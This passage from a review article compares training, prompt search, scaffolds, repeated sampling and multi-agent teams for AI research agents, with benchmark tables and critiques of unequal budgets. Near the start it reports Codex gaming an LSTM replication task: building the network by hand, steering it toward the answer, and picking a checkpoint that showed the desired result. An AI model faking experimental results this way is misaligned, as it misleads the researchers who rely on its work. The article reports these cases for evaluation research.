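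### How Faraday directs Codex

Faraday, the trained Qwen3.6-27B, calls Codex by running a script. Codex can see the files in the working directory but not the task description or Faraday's earlier reasoning, so Faraday's request has to include anything else Codex needs to know, such as which graphics processor is available. When Codex finishes, Faraday receives a record of its commands, output and messages, and can continue the same session, start a new one or run several at once. Faraday's instructions recommend many small requests because a mistake in a large one wastes more of the hour.

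One training task comes from a 2002 paper on LSTMs, a type of neural network that processes sequences. The network has to learn to produce a regular series of rectangular pulses. At first it failed to learn, whether Codex worked alone or Faraday directed it. Under Faraday, Codex then tried to construct the network by hand, which would have made the plot useless as a test of learning. Faraday stopped this and found a way to train the network. When Codex worked alone, it used starting weights and extra training objectives that steered the network towards the answer, then picked a saved version that showed the desired result. Falck and colleagues took such examples from the tasks on which Faraday had its largest leads, so the examples illustrate good direction but not how often Faraday provides it.

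Each training step used ten tasks, with eight attempts at each. Because GRPO gives every token in an attempt the same advantage, Falck and colleagues asked the judge to estimate how much each turn contributed. If turn k has nₖ tokens and a weight of uₖ, the program rescales the weights so that

Σ uₖnₖ = Σ nₖ

and multiplies the advantage in each turn by its weight. Suppose an attempt has an advantage of 0.9 and two turns, with 100 and 300 tokens, and the judge gives the shorter turn three times the weight of the longer one. The rescaled weights are 2 and 2/3, so tokens in the shorter turn get an advantage of 1.8 and those in the longer turn 0.6. The average over all 400 tokens is still 0.9. When Falck and colleagues removed this step late in training, the reward collapsed after about 50 steps.

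Training ran in stages, partly to save money and partly because Falck and colleagues were still finding out how to keep it stable.

| Steps | Coding model | Time per attempt | Main change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–100 | GPT-5.4 mini | 30 minutes | Starting settings, with one grade per attempt |
| 101–382 | GPT-5.4 mini | 30 minutes | Learning rate doubled |
| 383–489 | GPT-5.5 | 60 minutes | Stronger coding model and more time |
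| 491–635 | GPT-5.5 | 60 minutes | Three grades per attempt, and separate credit for each turn |
| 636–659 | GPT-5.5 | 60 minutes | Corrected captions in 17% of the tasks |

### How the arms compared

For the final test, every agent made eight attempts at each task under the same limits. Besides the four arms with GPT-5.5, Falck and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4.8 and the open-weight model GLM-5.2, both in Claude Code.

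| Arm | What ran | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Codex alone | GPT-5.5 with a one-line prompt | Slightly below Claude |
| Codex with a searched prompt | GPT-5.5 with a long prompt | No meaningful gain over the one-line prompt |
| Claude | Claude Opus 4.8 in Claude Code | Best of the agents Faraday had to beat |
| Untrained director | Qwen3.6-27B directing Codex | Weakest |
| Faraday | Trained Qwen3.6-27B directing Codex | Strongest |

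Faraday beat both Claude and Codex on 73% of the 242 tasks it had trained on and 60% of the 68 held-out tasks. Three equally good agents would each come first on about a third of the tasks, so 60% is a clear lead. But Faraday's average score on the held-out tasks was only 6% better than Claude's and 8% better than that of Codex alone. All these scores come from the rubric judge, but human experts usually agreed with it in a sample of cases where it gave Faraday a clear lead.

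The comparison between Faraday and the untrained director is the cleanest evidence for training, because both used the same scaffold and coding model. Training took the system from last place to first. What Faraday learned is less clear. Falck and colleagues emphasise that it runs the real experiment where other agents take shortcuts, as in the LSTM task. But on the training tasks, Faraday only matched Claude on scientific honesty and on whether the experiment tests what the paper describes. Its lead came from the other three criteria: resemblance to the original figure, support for the paper's claim and use of the computing budget. On average, it seems to have gained more from doing fuller experiments than from avoiding fake ones.

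Falck and colleagues also trained Qwen to do the whole job, including the coding, without Codex. This version scored lower than Faraday, even though it had 60 minutes per attempt at a point when Faraday had 30, and its training collapsed after about 300 steps. The comparison was imperfect because this version used the settings of Faraday's last stage from the beginning. Still, it suggests that Faraday depended heavily on the stronger model it was directing, and that the same training could not turn a 27B model into a substitute for GPT-5.5.

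### Whether prompt search had a fair chance

Falck and colleagues conclude that prompting does not appear able to match the gain from training, but their training run made about 27 times as many attempts as their prompt search. The search made 1,920 attempts and used nearly every training task once. Training took 659 steps of 80 attempts each, or about 52,700 attempts, and used each task about 27 times. The difference in computing time was somewhat smaller, because 58% of the training steps limited attempts to 30 minutes. If every attempt had run to its limit, the search would have taken 1,920 hours and training about 37,400. The 30-minute attempts also used the cheaper GPT-5.4 mini.

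More rounds of the same search might not have helped. The final prompt calls its instruction to use the full hour the most ignored rule, and notes that agents submit their work with more than 40 minutes left. The search had found a real problem and added the right advice to the prompt, but GPT-5.5 did not follow it. This is the best support for Falck and colleagues' conclusion. In Fulcrum's poetry task, a fresh start or a shorter history kept agents working when instructions did not. A scaffold of that kind might have fixed the problem in Codex without training, but Falck and colleagues did not test one.

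They also searched for a better prompt only for Codex working alone. Training improved the director, but they did not search for a better prompt for the untrained director or replace it with a stronger untrained model such as Claude. Either change might have achieved part of the gain from training. Their search method was also simpler than GEPA, because the comparison used the last prompt written rather than the best of a pool.

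The reported scores for the prompt found by search are averages over all the tasks, and Faraday had been trained on most of them. Falck and colleagues have good evidence that Faraday beat the prompt from one short search on plain Codex, but they have not tested how well a longer search or a better scaffold would do.

### Search against training on one open model

Yuksekgonul, Koceja and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Discover at Test Time*, gave search and training the same model and the same number of attempts. Their aim was not a generally better scientist but a single record-breaking solution to one open problem. They worked with OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b on problems with a numerical score, and compared three ways to use 25,600 attempts:

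- Best-of-25,600 makes independent attempts with a frozen model and keeps the best.
- OpenEvolve, an open-source version of Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, also leaves the model frozen but puts earlier solutions into new prompts for it to improve.
- TTT-Discover, their own method, reuses earlier solutions and also trains the model on its attempts at the problem.

TTT-Discover runs for 50 steps. In each step it picks eight starting points from its store of earlier solutions, makes 64 attempts to improve each one, scores the results and updates the weights. It picks the starting solutions s with the highest values of

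Q(s) + c · P(s) · √(1 + T) / (1 + n(s)).

Q(s) is the best score that any attempt starting from s has reached, and P(s) is larger for solutions that rank higher in the store. T is the total number of attempts to improve a stored solution, n(s) is the number of those attempts that started from s or its descendants, and c sets how much the program explores. A solution with few attempts gets a bonus, so the search does not keep returning to one early success.

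The training differs from GRPO because only the best solution matters. An attempt with reward R gets the weight

w = e^(βR) / average of e^(βR) over the group,

and its advantage is w − 1, apart from a penalty for drifting too far from the original model. Take the four attempts from the earlier GRPO example, with rewards of 0.1, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.9. With β = 5, their advantages change from −1, −0.33, −0.33 and 1.67 to −0.93, −0.82, −0.82 and 2.58. The new rule treats the mediocre attempts almost as harshly as the worst one and pushes the model much harder towards the best. Yuksekgonul and colleagues adjust β during the run, since a large value makes early training unstable and a small one has too little effect later, when improvements are tiny.

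The table compares the arms on most of their problems. A dash means that they report no OpenEvolve result.

| Problem | Best earlier result | Best-of-25,600 | OpenEvolve | TTT-Discover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erdős' minimum overlap problem (lower is better) | 0.380924 | 0.380906 | 0.380965 | 0.380876 |
| First autocorrelation inequality (lower is better) | 1.50314 | 1.51004 | 1.50719 | 1.50287 |
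| Second autocorrelation inequality (higher is better) | 0.9610 | 0.9344 | 0.9449 | 0.9591 |
| Matrix program on an H100 processor (microseconds) | 1,371 | 5,390 | – | 1,161 |
| Fishing-net programming contest (higher is better) | 566,997 | 554,171 | – | 567,062 |
| Removing noise from blood-cell data (higher is better) | 0.64 | 0.62 | 0.70 | 0.71 |
| Removing noise from lung-cell data (higher is better) | 0.64 | 0.65 | 0.71 | 0.73 |

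With the base model fixed, training gave better results on every problem in the table, though sometimes only narrowly. On the cell data, OpenEvolve came within one or two hundredths of the trained model's score, even though it was handicapped by prompts that grew so long that many attempts ran out of space before the model finished its answer. Eric Sun of MIT, who reviewed the cell-data result, cautioned that better scores on such a benchmark may not lead to new biological insight.

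Changing the base model could matter as much as training. AlphaEvolve, which used frozen Gemini models, still holds the record on the second autocorrelation inequality. Independent attempts by frozen gpt-oss-120b were enough to beat AlphaEvolve's earlier record on the Erdős problem. But training could also make up for a smaller model. Qwen3-8B trained with TTT-Discover outperformed gpt-oss-120b in OpenEvolve on all three mathematics problems.

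Yuksekgonul and colleagues separated the effect of training from that of the scaffold in an experiment on the matrix program. They switched each on and off while holding the number of attempts constant. These are the runtimes of the best programs, in microseconds.

| Model | Every attempt starts from scratch | Attempts start from earlier solutions |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen | 5,352 | 2,061 |
| Trained | 5,274 | 1,203 |

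Reusing earlier solutions cut the runtime by 61% without training, while training without reuse cut it by less than 2%. Training cut the runtime by a further 42% once the reuse scaffold was in place, so the best result came from using both.

That last gain came from the new training rule. When Yuksekgonul and colleagues kept the scaffold but trained the model to raise its average reward, as ordinary reinforcement learning does, the best program ran in 1,986 microseconds, only 4% less time than the best program from a frozen model. On this problem, a good scaffold almost matched ordinary training but fell far behind training designed to find a single excellent solution. Each figure is for the best program from one run, so a lucky early find could shift it.

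Each run costs about $500 and trains the model to solve only one problem. The method also needs a score that can rise gradually, so it cannot yet learn from problems where an answer is either right or wrong.

### Choosing molecules and proteins to test

Drug researchers often have thousands of candidate molecules and can test only a few. Bayesian optimisation is a standard statistical method for choosing which ones. A program fits a model to the results so far, predicts how well each remaining candidate will do, and estimates how uncertain each prediction is. It then selects a batch to test, adds the results to its data and repeats. One common rule selects the candidates with the highest μ + σ√β, where μ is the prediction, σ is its uncertainty and β sets how much weight uncertainty gets.

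*When Do LLMs Improve Bayesian Optimization?*, a NeurIPS 2025 workshop paper, compares such rules with language models used in three ways. Some models chose candidates from a prompt alone, and others worked in an agent scaffold with chemical and statistical tools. The researchers also fine-tuned models on synthetic records of optimisation runs to imitate statistical methods, but tested the fine-tuned models only on proteins.

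The molecules were candidates for binding to two proteins, TYK2 and D2R. In the TYK2 test, the researchers made the search harder by drawing all the initial results from one group of similar molecules. The protein task was to choose the amino acids at four key positions in GB1 or TrpB. The table shows the percentage of the best candidates (the top 2% of molecules or the top 0.5% of protein sequences) that each method found.

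| Method | TYK2 molecules | D2R molecules | GB1, 60 tests | GB1, 480 tests | TrpB, 60 tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best statistical rule | 45 | 80 | 1.2 | 23.1 | 0.9 |
| GPT-5 with a prompt | 19 | 61 | 1.4 | 7.4 | 1.6 |
| Qwen3-32B with a prompt | 17 | 53 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 1.1 |
| Simple agent with tools | 54 | 78 | 0.5 | 19.4 | 0.7 |
| Fine-tuned model | – | – | 0.8 | 5.3 | 0.4 |

The protein percentages are small because four positions allow 160,000 sequences, and 800 of them are in the top 0.5%. Even a perfect method could find only 60 of those 800 in 60 tests.

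The study did not use the same base model for all the methods. Its closest comparison is between Qwen3-32B with a prompt and the agents, which used Qwen3-32B for planning. On molecules, the scaffold made a large difference. The models could describe a sensible strategy but could not carry it out on long lists of molecules written in SMILES, a notation that represents a molecule's structure as a line of text. GPT-5, for example, selected molecules for their sulfonyl groups when they contained no sulphur. Tools could filter the lists reliably.

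With short protein sequences and only 60 tests, the models could use what they knew about amino acids, and GPT-5 with a prompt beat the agent. DeepSeek-R1, another reasoning model, did best on TrpB, where it found 2.2% of the top sequences. With 480 tests, there was much more data to learn from, and the statistical rules and the agent were far ahead. Results varied considerably between runs, so GPT-5's 0.2-point lead over the best rule on GB1 means little.

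Fine-tuning did not produce the best result anywhere in this table. The fine-tuned model ran 30 times faster than Qwen3-32B and found more of the best GB1 sequences. But it had learned to copy statistical methods that anyone can run directly, and those methods did better. The comparison did not test training a model on the results of its own experiments, so it provides little evidence against the kind of training Faraday received.

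*Bayesian Optimization for Biochemical Discovery with LLMs*, a preprint on the same work, reports that removing information from the prompt sometimes helped. When the prompt did not identify the protein, GPT-5 found 2.0% of the best GB1 sequences instead of 1.4%. Much of that gain was luck, because GPT-5 tended to start with four copies of the amino acid alanine, which works well in GB1. On TrpB, the same change reduced the share of the best sequences it found from 1.6% to 1.0%.

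*LLMs for Bayesian Optimization in Scientific Domains* (2025) tested whether language-model agents learn from the experimental results in their prompts by replacing the real results with random ones. The agents chose new experiments about equally well either way, so they were hardly learning from the results. Simple statistical methods beat them on both gene and molecule tasks. A hybrid that combined a language model with an explicit selection method matched or beat the statistical methods, so changing the model's weights is not the only way to improve on prompting.

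### Prompts and scaffolds on chemistry questions

Exler, Raimann and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Based Scientific Assistants for Knowledge Extraction*, compared prompt search with several scaffolds at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology. They used ChemBench, a set of more than 2,700 chemistry questions in nine categories. They did not train a model, so they can only compare prompting with scaffolding.

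The prompt search used Llama 3 70B and ten questions from each category, with the remaining questions kept for the final test. An evolutionary algorithm started with 50 prompts and ran for 50 rounds, removing weaker prompts and having the model combine and alter the survivors. A much simpler method asked the model for variations on one handwritten prompt and kept the best. The handwritten prompt scored 53.4%, and the simpler method reached 60.6%. Five runs of the evolutionary algorithm averaged 55.5%, worse than the simpler method, and ranged from 38.2% to 60.9%.

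This algorithm used only scores, without the written feedback on failures that GEPA relies on. The best prompt mostly tells Llama that it is a sophisticated model with exceptional knowledge of chemistry, and gives no advice on how to solve a chemistry problem. A gain of seven points from such a prompt suggests that the original prompt was poor, or that the model was sensitive to details of wording that have little to do with chemistry.

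The scaffold experiments also included three sizes of DeepSeek R1. In the retrieval scaffolds, the model could search for scientific papers and convert SMILES text into chemical names. In the critique loop, the model wrote an analysis, criticised it and tried again, five times. In the group scaffold, a smaller model wrote several analyses, and a larger one reviewed them and answered. The table shows average scores across the nine categories, in per cent.

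| Scaffold | Llama 3 70B | DeepSeek R1 1.5B | DeepSeek R1 32B | DeepSeek R1 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieval | 64.6 | – | – | – |
| Retrieval and reasoning | 65.0 | 35.9 | 68.4 | 69.8 |
| Critique loop | 57.8 | 41.5 | 71.4 | 73.1 |
| Group | 61.0 | 40.6 | 72.0 | 69.8 |
| Group with retrieval | 58.6 | 39.5 | 68.4 | 68.9 |

Llama did best with retrieval, which raised its average by about 8%, or roughly five points. It did worse with the critique loop than with no scaffold. For the largest DeepSeek model, the critique loop scored highest and retrieval helped little. The critique loop's lead over the group scaffold came from one category, where the group scaffold scored unusually badly, at 27.7% compared with 57.0%. In the other eight categories, the two were level on average.

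Exler and colleagues describe the best DeepSeek results as improvements of 120% and 122%. These figures must mean 120% and 122% of the baseline, since more than doubling a score of about 60% would take it past 100%. The baseline was Llama without a scaffold, so the real improvement of about 20% combines the effects of a new scaffold and a new model. Switching from Llama to the 70B DeepSeek model added 15 points in the critique loop but five with retrieval and reasoning. The best and worst scaffolds were seven points apart with Llama and four points apart with the 70B DeepSeek model.

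The prompt and scaffold experiments used different baselines, so Llama's seven-point gain from a better prompt and five-point gain from retrieval do not show which method helped more. Exler and colleagues suggest testing their scaffolds on models fine-tuned for chemistry or tool use, which would add the missing comparison with training.

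## Which budget should be equal?

Falck and colleagues gave training about 27 times as many attempts as prompt search, and training did better. In the GEPA paper, prompt search did better than training with far fewer attempts. Both comparisons count attempts, but a laboratory may be more limited by another resource, and the better method can depend on which resource the researchers hold equal.

| Equal resource | When it makes sense | What it can hide |
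|---|---|---|
| Rollouts during development | Each attempt is slow or needs scarce equipment | One arm's rollouts may cost far more than another's |
| Labelled examples | Experts or experiments must supply each grade | Extra thinking about each label |
| Tokens per task at use | The aim is to isolate the effect of a scaffold | Price differences between models, and the cost of tools |
| Money | Someone has to choose a system to buy | Prices change within months |
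| Wall-clock time | There is a deadline | Parallel calls that save time but not money |
| Human effort | A small group has to build the system itself | Almost nobody records it |

Researchers can rarely equalise more than one or two of these at once. Fulcrum's fresh starts used the same number of labels but more than twice as many tokens. The AutoScientists team matched the single agent it was compared with on computing time but not on the cost of model calls, so a laboratory with idle processors and little money might prefer the single agent.

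*PACE* (Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, 2026) proposes a rule for comparing methods with unequal budgets. Researchers choose which resources matter before seeing any results. A method's win counts only if the other method used at least as much of each chosen resource, and a tie or loss counts against it only if the other method used no more of any of them. If rollouts are the chosen resource, GEPA's average win over training counts, but Faraday's win over the searched prompt does not show what a longer search would have found. The paper's list of resources includes tokens, money, time, samples and tool calls but omits labels and human effort, which matter a great deal when one of the methods is training.

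### When a one-off cost pays for itself

Training costs money once, before the first real task, while a scaffold adds to the cost of every task. Lee, Kim and Ryu, in *Before You Build a Multi-Agent System*, use this difference to argue that the cheaper method depends on how a laboratory will use the system. Suppose two methods do equally good work. Method 1 has the higher fixed cost (F₁ against F₂) but the lower cost per task (v₁ against v₂). It becomes cheaper overall after

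N = (F₁ − F₂) / (v₂ − v₁)

tasks. For example, if $30,000 of training cuts the cost per task from $4 to $1, the training pays for itself after 10,000 tasks. A laboratory that stops after 1,000 tasks has paid $31 for each, including its share of the training. After 100,000 tasks the figure is $1.30.

At 100 tasks a week, reaching 10,000 would take almost two years. By then the provider may have replaced the model, and prices may have changed. If both costs per task halved straight after training, the saving per task would shrink to $1.50 and the break-even point would rise to 20,000 tasks.

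Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2024), in *AI Agents That Matter*, calculated break-even points for a HotpotQA agent. A standard optimiser had filled the agent's prompt with up to eight worked examples. Kapoor and colleagues spent more on a search for shorter prompts that were about as accurate. With GPT-3.5, the search cost $2.71 instead of $0.03, but each question then cost 0.17 cents instead of 0.38. The longer search paid for itself after 1,275 questions, or 1,332 with Llama 3 70B. These figures include only model calls, and an hour of a researcher's time would have cost more than the whole search.

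A method with a higher fixed cost never breaks even if it also costs more per task. Samaya's trained advisor adds to the cost of every question, so the only reason to use it over the plain agent is that the answers are better. The agent's high-effort setting, however, cost $0.67 more per question than the advised agent and scored slightly lower. Compared with that setting, the advisor would recover the roughly $7,000 spent on its training data after about 10,000 questions.

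### Why repeated sampling is the baseline

Most scaffolds call the model many times, and many calls improve results even without a scaffold. If each attempt at a task succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

If a single attempt has a 20% chance of success, the chance that at least one independent attempt succeeds is 67% with five attempts and 89% with ten. A scaffold that makes ten calls and raises success on such a task from 20% to 60% may therefore have done worse than ten plain attempts. So every scaffold should have to beat repeated sampling, not just a single answer.

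The formula applies to one task at a time, and applying it to an average success rate gives results that are much too high. In *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026), a small model answered each of 512 school mathematics problems 32 times, and about 21% of the answers were right. If every problem had been equally hard, the model would have solved nearly all of them within 32 attempts. It solved only 77%, because it almost never got some of the problems right.

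A right answer among 32 is useless unless something can pick it out. The same experiment tried several ways of choosing.

| How the final answer was chosen | Correct (%) |
|---|---|
| One answer, no selection | 20.9 |
| Most frequent answer | 45.5 |
| Perfect checker | 77.2 |
| Checker with 10% of its verdicts reversed | 53.1 |
| Checker with 30% of its verdicts reversed | 28.7 |
| Checker that looks only at the format | 21.3 |

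On hard problems, even a checker that is rarely wrong can approve more wrong answers than right ones, because wrong answers far outnumber right ones. If 2 of 32 answers are right, a checker that errs 10% of the time will approve, on average, 1.8 right answers and 3 wrong ones.

*Mining or Synthesis* (2026) reports that the more attempts it takes before a checker accepts an answer, the more likely that answer is to be wrong. With a checker that accepts all right answers and 5% of wrong ones, about 5% of accepted answers are wrong when half of the model's answers are right. That share rises to 83% when only one answer in a hundred is right.

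Repeated sampling is therefore most useful where a computer can check the work reliably, as it can with formal proofs and some software. In *Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024), one model fixed 15.9% of a set of real software bugs when it had one attempt at each. When it had 250 attempts at each, at least one attempt succeeded for 56% of the bugs. The best single-attempt system at the time fixed 43%. Literature reviews have no such automatic check, so someone who asked for 250 of them would have to read them.

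Kapoor and colleagues showed in 2024 that few agent builders had tried this baseline. On HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems that come with example tests, they ran three simple methods that try again when the code fails those tests. "Retry" called GPT-4 up to five times. "Warming" did the same with more randomness in the later attempts. "Escalation" started with a cheap model and moved to more expensive ones. These are the results with the June 2023 versions of the GPT models.

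| Method | Accuracy (%) | Cost of all 164 problems |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, one attempt | 86.5 | $2.94 |
| Retry | 88.8 | $3.95 |
| Warming | 90.6 | $3.88 |
| Escalation | 87.6 | $0.42 |
| LDB, an agent that debugs its code | 91.2 | $9.31 |
| Reflexion, an agent that comments on its failures | 80.2 | $8.29 |
| LATS, an agent that explores a tree of solutions | 83.5 | $360.02 |

LDB solved about one more problem than warming and cost more than twice as much. HumanEval is easy by current standards, and Kapoor and colleagues thought planning and reflection might still help on harder programming tasks.

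### Simple search against elaborate search

*Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (Gideoni, Risi and Gal, 2026) studies the question on harder problems. It compares two simple methods with elaborate systems for code evolution, the technique behind AlphaEvolve, in which a language model repeatedly improves and recombines programs. The first simple method asks a model for many independent programs and keeps the best. The second works in rounds and shows the model a random selection of the programs that ran successfully in the previous round.

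| Tasks | Equal budget | Elaborate system | Independent programs did as well or better | Programs in rounds did as well or better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 mathematical problems | $20 of model calls | ShinkaEvolve | 4 of 9 | 6 of 9 |
| 10 optimisation problems | 50 programs | ShinkaEvolve | 8 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| 10 machine-learning competitions | 24 hours | AIDE | 2 of 10 | 6 of 10 |

Working in rounds worked well under all three budgets. Independent sampling did badly in the competitions, where a model probably gains more from seeing what earlier programs did. But on the mathematical problems, an equal time limit would have favoured the simple methods even more than equal spending. They finished in one to three hours because many of their programs could run at once, while ShinkaEvolve took about ten hours.

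Gideoni and colleagues expect their results to hold for much larger budgets. Yuksekgonul and colleagues' experiment with 25,600 attempts supports this only in part. With a frozen model, building on earlier solutions produced a much faster matrix program than starting from scratch each time. This is strong evidence against independent sampling, but not against the simple method with rounds, which also reuses earlier work. A budget of $20 was also too small for some problems. In the search for the largest set of spheres that can touch a central one in 11 dimensions, ShinkaEvolve found 402 and both simple methods found 438. AlphaEvolve had found 593, probably with a much larger budget.

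The study also measured some of the effects of human effort, which such comparisons usually ignore. ShinkaEvolve's standard prompt for packing circles into a square contains expert hints, such as where to put the larger circles and which optimisation software to use. All three runs with the hints reached the best result that ShinkaEvolve's developers had published, compared with one of three runs without them. On another problem, Gideoni and colleagues rewrote the mathematical formulation so that programs could search a wider class of functions. Every method then improved its bound from 0.3521 to 0.3482, a larger gain than any had made by searching under the old formulation. A comparison that gives two methods the same financial budget can therefore still be very unequal if an expert has spent a week working on one of them.

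### Single agents against teams

Teams of agents almost always make many calls, so the choice of baseline matters especially for them. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi collected results from nine studies. In 123 comparisons, a team had beaten a single answer, but in 53 of those the team no longer won when the single agent could also sample several answers.

One of the nine studies, by Choi and colleagues, had five agents answer a question and then debate it. A single answer was right 67.0% of the time on average, and the debate raised this to 71.5%. However, a majority vote over the five answers the agents gave before the debate was right 74.7% of the time, about three points more than the debate. By Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's formula, two rounds of debate among five agents use as many tokens as 20 independent answers if questions and answers are equally long, because in the second round each agent also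 reads what the other four wrote.

These were mostly questions that a model can answer without tools. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) tested agents that had to act, in 260 combinations of model, task and team design. On financial analysis, the best team design raised average success from 34.9% to 63.1%. One agent could read regulatory news while others read company filings or assessed the effect on operations. On a planning task in the game Minecraft, the single agent succeeded 56.8% of the time. All four team designs did worse, and the weakest succeeded 17.0% of the time. Making a wall takes three steps that depend on each other, so splitting up the job only adds messages between agents. On average across the study, teams lowered success by 0.3%.

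Kim and colleagues gave the teams and the single agent the same maximum number of iterations and described their computing budgets as equal, but by their own measurements the teams used between 1.6 and 6.2 times as many tokens. The teams lost at planning despite using more tokens, so they would only do worse at equal tokens. Their win on finance is harder to judge because a single agent with the same number of tokens might have narrowed the gap, though 28 points is a large gap.

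Some of the equal-compute evidence favors teams. In *Multi-Agent Reasoning Improves Compute Efficiency* (2026), a mixture of agents, in which later calls combine the answers of earlier ones, was more accurate for its compute than majority voting on MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice exam. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi found the opposite on the same exam, using one open-weight model. The results may differ because a mixture can combine different models, and a second model may add knowledge that no number of samples from the first would provide.

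### AstaBench and the price of an answer

Laboratories paying for an agent care more about its bill than its token count. *AstaBench* (Bragg, D'Arcy and colleagues, 2025) therefore reports a score and a cost in dollars for each agent. It tests 57 agents on all or part of a suite of more than 2,400 problems, from literature searches and data analysis to complete research projects. It also supplies standard tools, including a search engine limited to papers published before a set date, and records which agents use other tools instead.

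A program calculates the cost by logging how many tokens each model used and multiplying them by prices from a frozen table, so a price cut doesn't make an agent tested later look more efficient than one tested earlier. If Bragg and colleagues update the table, they recalculate all the costs. The calculation includes providers' discounts for text they have already processed, but not those for accepting a slower service.

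In the 2025 results, Asta v0, an agent that Bragg and colleagues built for scientific work, had the highest overall score, at 53.0%. A plain ReAct loop with GPT-5 scored 44.0%. The same loop with the smaller GPT-5 mini scored 32% at $0.04 per problem, less than a tenth of what the best agents cost. The agents worth considering all lie on the Pareto frontier of score against cost, where no other agent is both cheaper and better.

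The dollar figures also show that price per token is a poor guide to total cost. Gemini Flash and Llama Scout cost between 3 and 25 times less per token than o3 or Claude Sonnet. But they often took extra steps or got stuck in loops, so a ReAct agent built on them could cost twice as much and score lower.

AstaBench's costs cover only the use of an agent. Bragg and colleagues acknowledge that Asta v0 took much more engineering than ReAct, but the plot does not include that engineering. It would be part of the fixed cost in the break-even formula, and a laboratory might have to repeat it when it changes models, since most of the paper's specialised agents did worse with GPT-5 than with earlier models.

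### Plotting score against budget

Scaffold builders can fairly object that equal budgets handicap methods designed to use more compute. If a team of agents can turn another $1,000 into a better experiment and a single agent can't, the team is worth having, even if it is wasteful with the first $10. An equal budget can also restrict a team's development. Dylan, Brennan and colleagues (2026) point out in *At Equal Inference Cost, Multi-Agent Structure Does Not Beat a Single Frozen Agent* that if a team makes three calls for every one by a single agent, it can explore only a third as much in a prompt search with a fixed number of calls.

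The study answered the objection by testing a second budget. It compared a single agent with a team of a planner, an executor and a critic, all running on the same frozen 7-billion-parameter model, on 134 simulated household tasks. With equal calls during the prompt search, the team solved 76.9% of the tasks and the single agent 75.4%, a difference of two tasks. With equal rollouts, which let the team make two to three times as many calls, both solved 73.9%, so the extra compute did not help. Even after the search with equal calls, the team needed 32 calls per task to the single agent's 18, for nearly the same score. A stronger model might make better use of the separate roles.

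Two budgets give only two points per arm, so a fuller answer is to run every arm at several budgets and plot its score against budget. Tran and Kiela (2026) collected the data for such curves in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* by capping thinking tokens at six levels. The table shows the percentage of correct answers, averaged over four models and two sets of questions that require linking several facts.

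| Arm | 100 tokens | 500 | 1,000 | 2,000 | 5,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 29.0 | 39.0 | 41.8 | 42.1 | 42.7 | 42.6 |
| Steps in sequence | 36.4 | 37.6 | 37.9 | 38.9 | 38.6 | 38.7 |
| Debate | 37.0 | 38.0 | 38.8 | 40.3 | 42.0 | 42.0 |
| Specialised roles | 36.3 | 36.5 | 38.1 | 39.8 | 41.7 | 42.3 |
| Separate answers and a judge | 28.0 | 31.0 | 33.3 | 37.2 | 41.1 | 42.0 |

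Whether debate beats a single agent depends on the token cap. Debate leads by eight points at 100 tokens, the single agent leads by three at 1,000, and they are nearly level at 10,000. The objection is partly right, because three of the team designs keep gaining from extra tokens after the single agent has stopped improving. But none of them overtakes it, and every setup except the sequential team ends up at about 42%. Equal caps also did not mean equal token use. With a cap of 1,000, Gemini 2.5 Flash typically used fewer than 300 tokens as a single agent and about 500 in the sequential team, so the single agent did at least as well with fewer tokens.

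Tran and Kiela also give a theoretical reason to expect this. Agents base their messages to each other on context that a single agent could read in full, so the messages can't contain more information about the answer than that context does. The argument assumes that the single agent uses its context perfectly. When Tran and Kiela replaced 70% of the context with random tokens, the sequential team did better than the single agent. They did not test agents with tools, whose separate searches can bring in new information.

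The same kind of plot would help to compare training with prompt search. Tiwari and colleagues found that prompt search improves faster at first and training overtakes it later, so the budget a study picks largely determines which method scores higher. Falck and colleagues report final scores for a short search and a long training run, which gives one point on each curve. Researchers can get the rest of a training curve with fairly little extra compute by testing versions of the model saved during training. Agents that know their budget need a separate run at each budget, because they may pace themselves differently, as Fulcrum's agents did.

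## Which part earned the gain?

Two methods can have the same fixed model and equal budgets and still differ in ways researchers don't mean to test. When Falck and colleagues searched for a better prompt for GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 wrote it, so any gain would have depended partly on Claude's knowledge. A tool can supply an ability that the model lacks, or even a judgement, like the SciAgentGym tool that rated how hard it is to swap one plasmid for another. A helper model also brings its own knowledge. The advisor that Asawa and colleagues trained for Kalamang probably passed vocabulary to GPT-4o mini rather than helping it use knowledge it already had.

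Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *"LLM Agent Performance" Is Not a Single Evaluation Target*, point out that even a model with fixed weights can give different outputs in different inference engines, the programs that run it. In a long task, one small difference can change every later step. A provider's content filter can also reject a request before the model answers, and a benchmark that checks only final answers will count that as the model's failure.

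### Comparing models and comparing systems

Suppose two models score 62 and 58 on the same benchmark. If both ran in the same scaffold with the same tools, budget and grader, the four-point gap is evidence about the models, at least in that scaffold. If each ran in an agent that its developers had tuned for it, the gap is between complete systems, and nobody can tell how much of it comes from the models. Zhu and colleagues argue that these are separate measurements that don't belong in one ranking. In their analogy to motor racing, a test bench compares engines, but a lap time also depends on the driver, tyres and strategy.

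They want researchers to decide in advance which parts belong to the candidate being tested. Everything else must stay the same, unless the researchers vary it to check whether a result holds up. In a model comparison, prompts, memory and planning are test conditions, so all the models must share them. In a system comparison, each candidate may use its own, and only the tasks, the grader and the resource limits must be the same.

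The comparison of Faraday with Claude Opus 4.8 in Claude Code is between whole systems, because the models, harnesses and prompts all differ. The comparison of FARS with plain Claude Code is also between whole systems.

It can be hard to give different models the same scaffold. OpenAI's strict mode for tool calls requires developers to mark every field of a tool's input as required, while Google's Gemini accepts only part of the usual specification language. One tool may therefore need two descriptions, which researchers can at best match closely and publish together. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that a shared scaffold may also suit some families of models better than others. A commercial agent built around one model is an especially awkward choice, because another model's score in it may mostly measure how well that model fits the agent.

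### Do models work best in their makers' harnesses?

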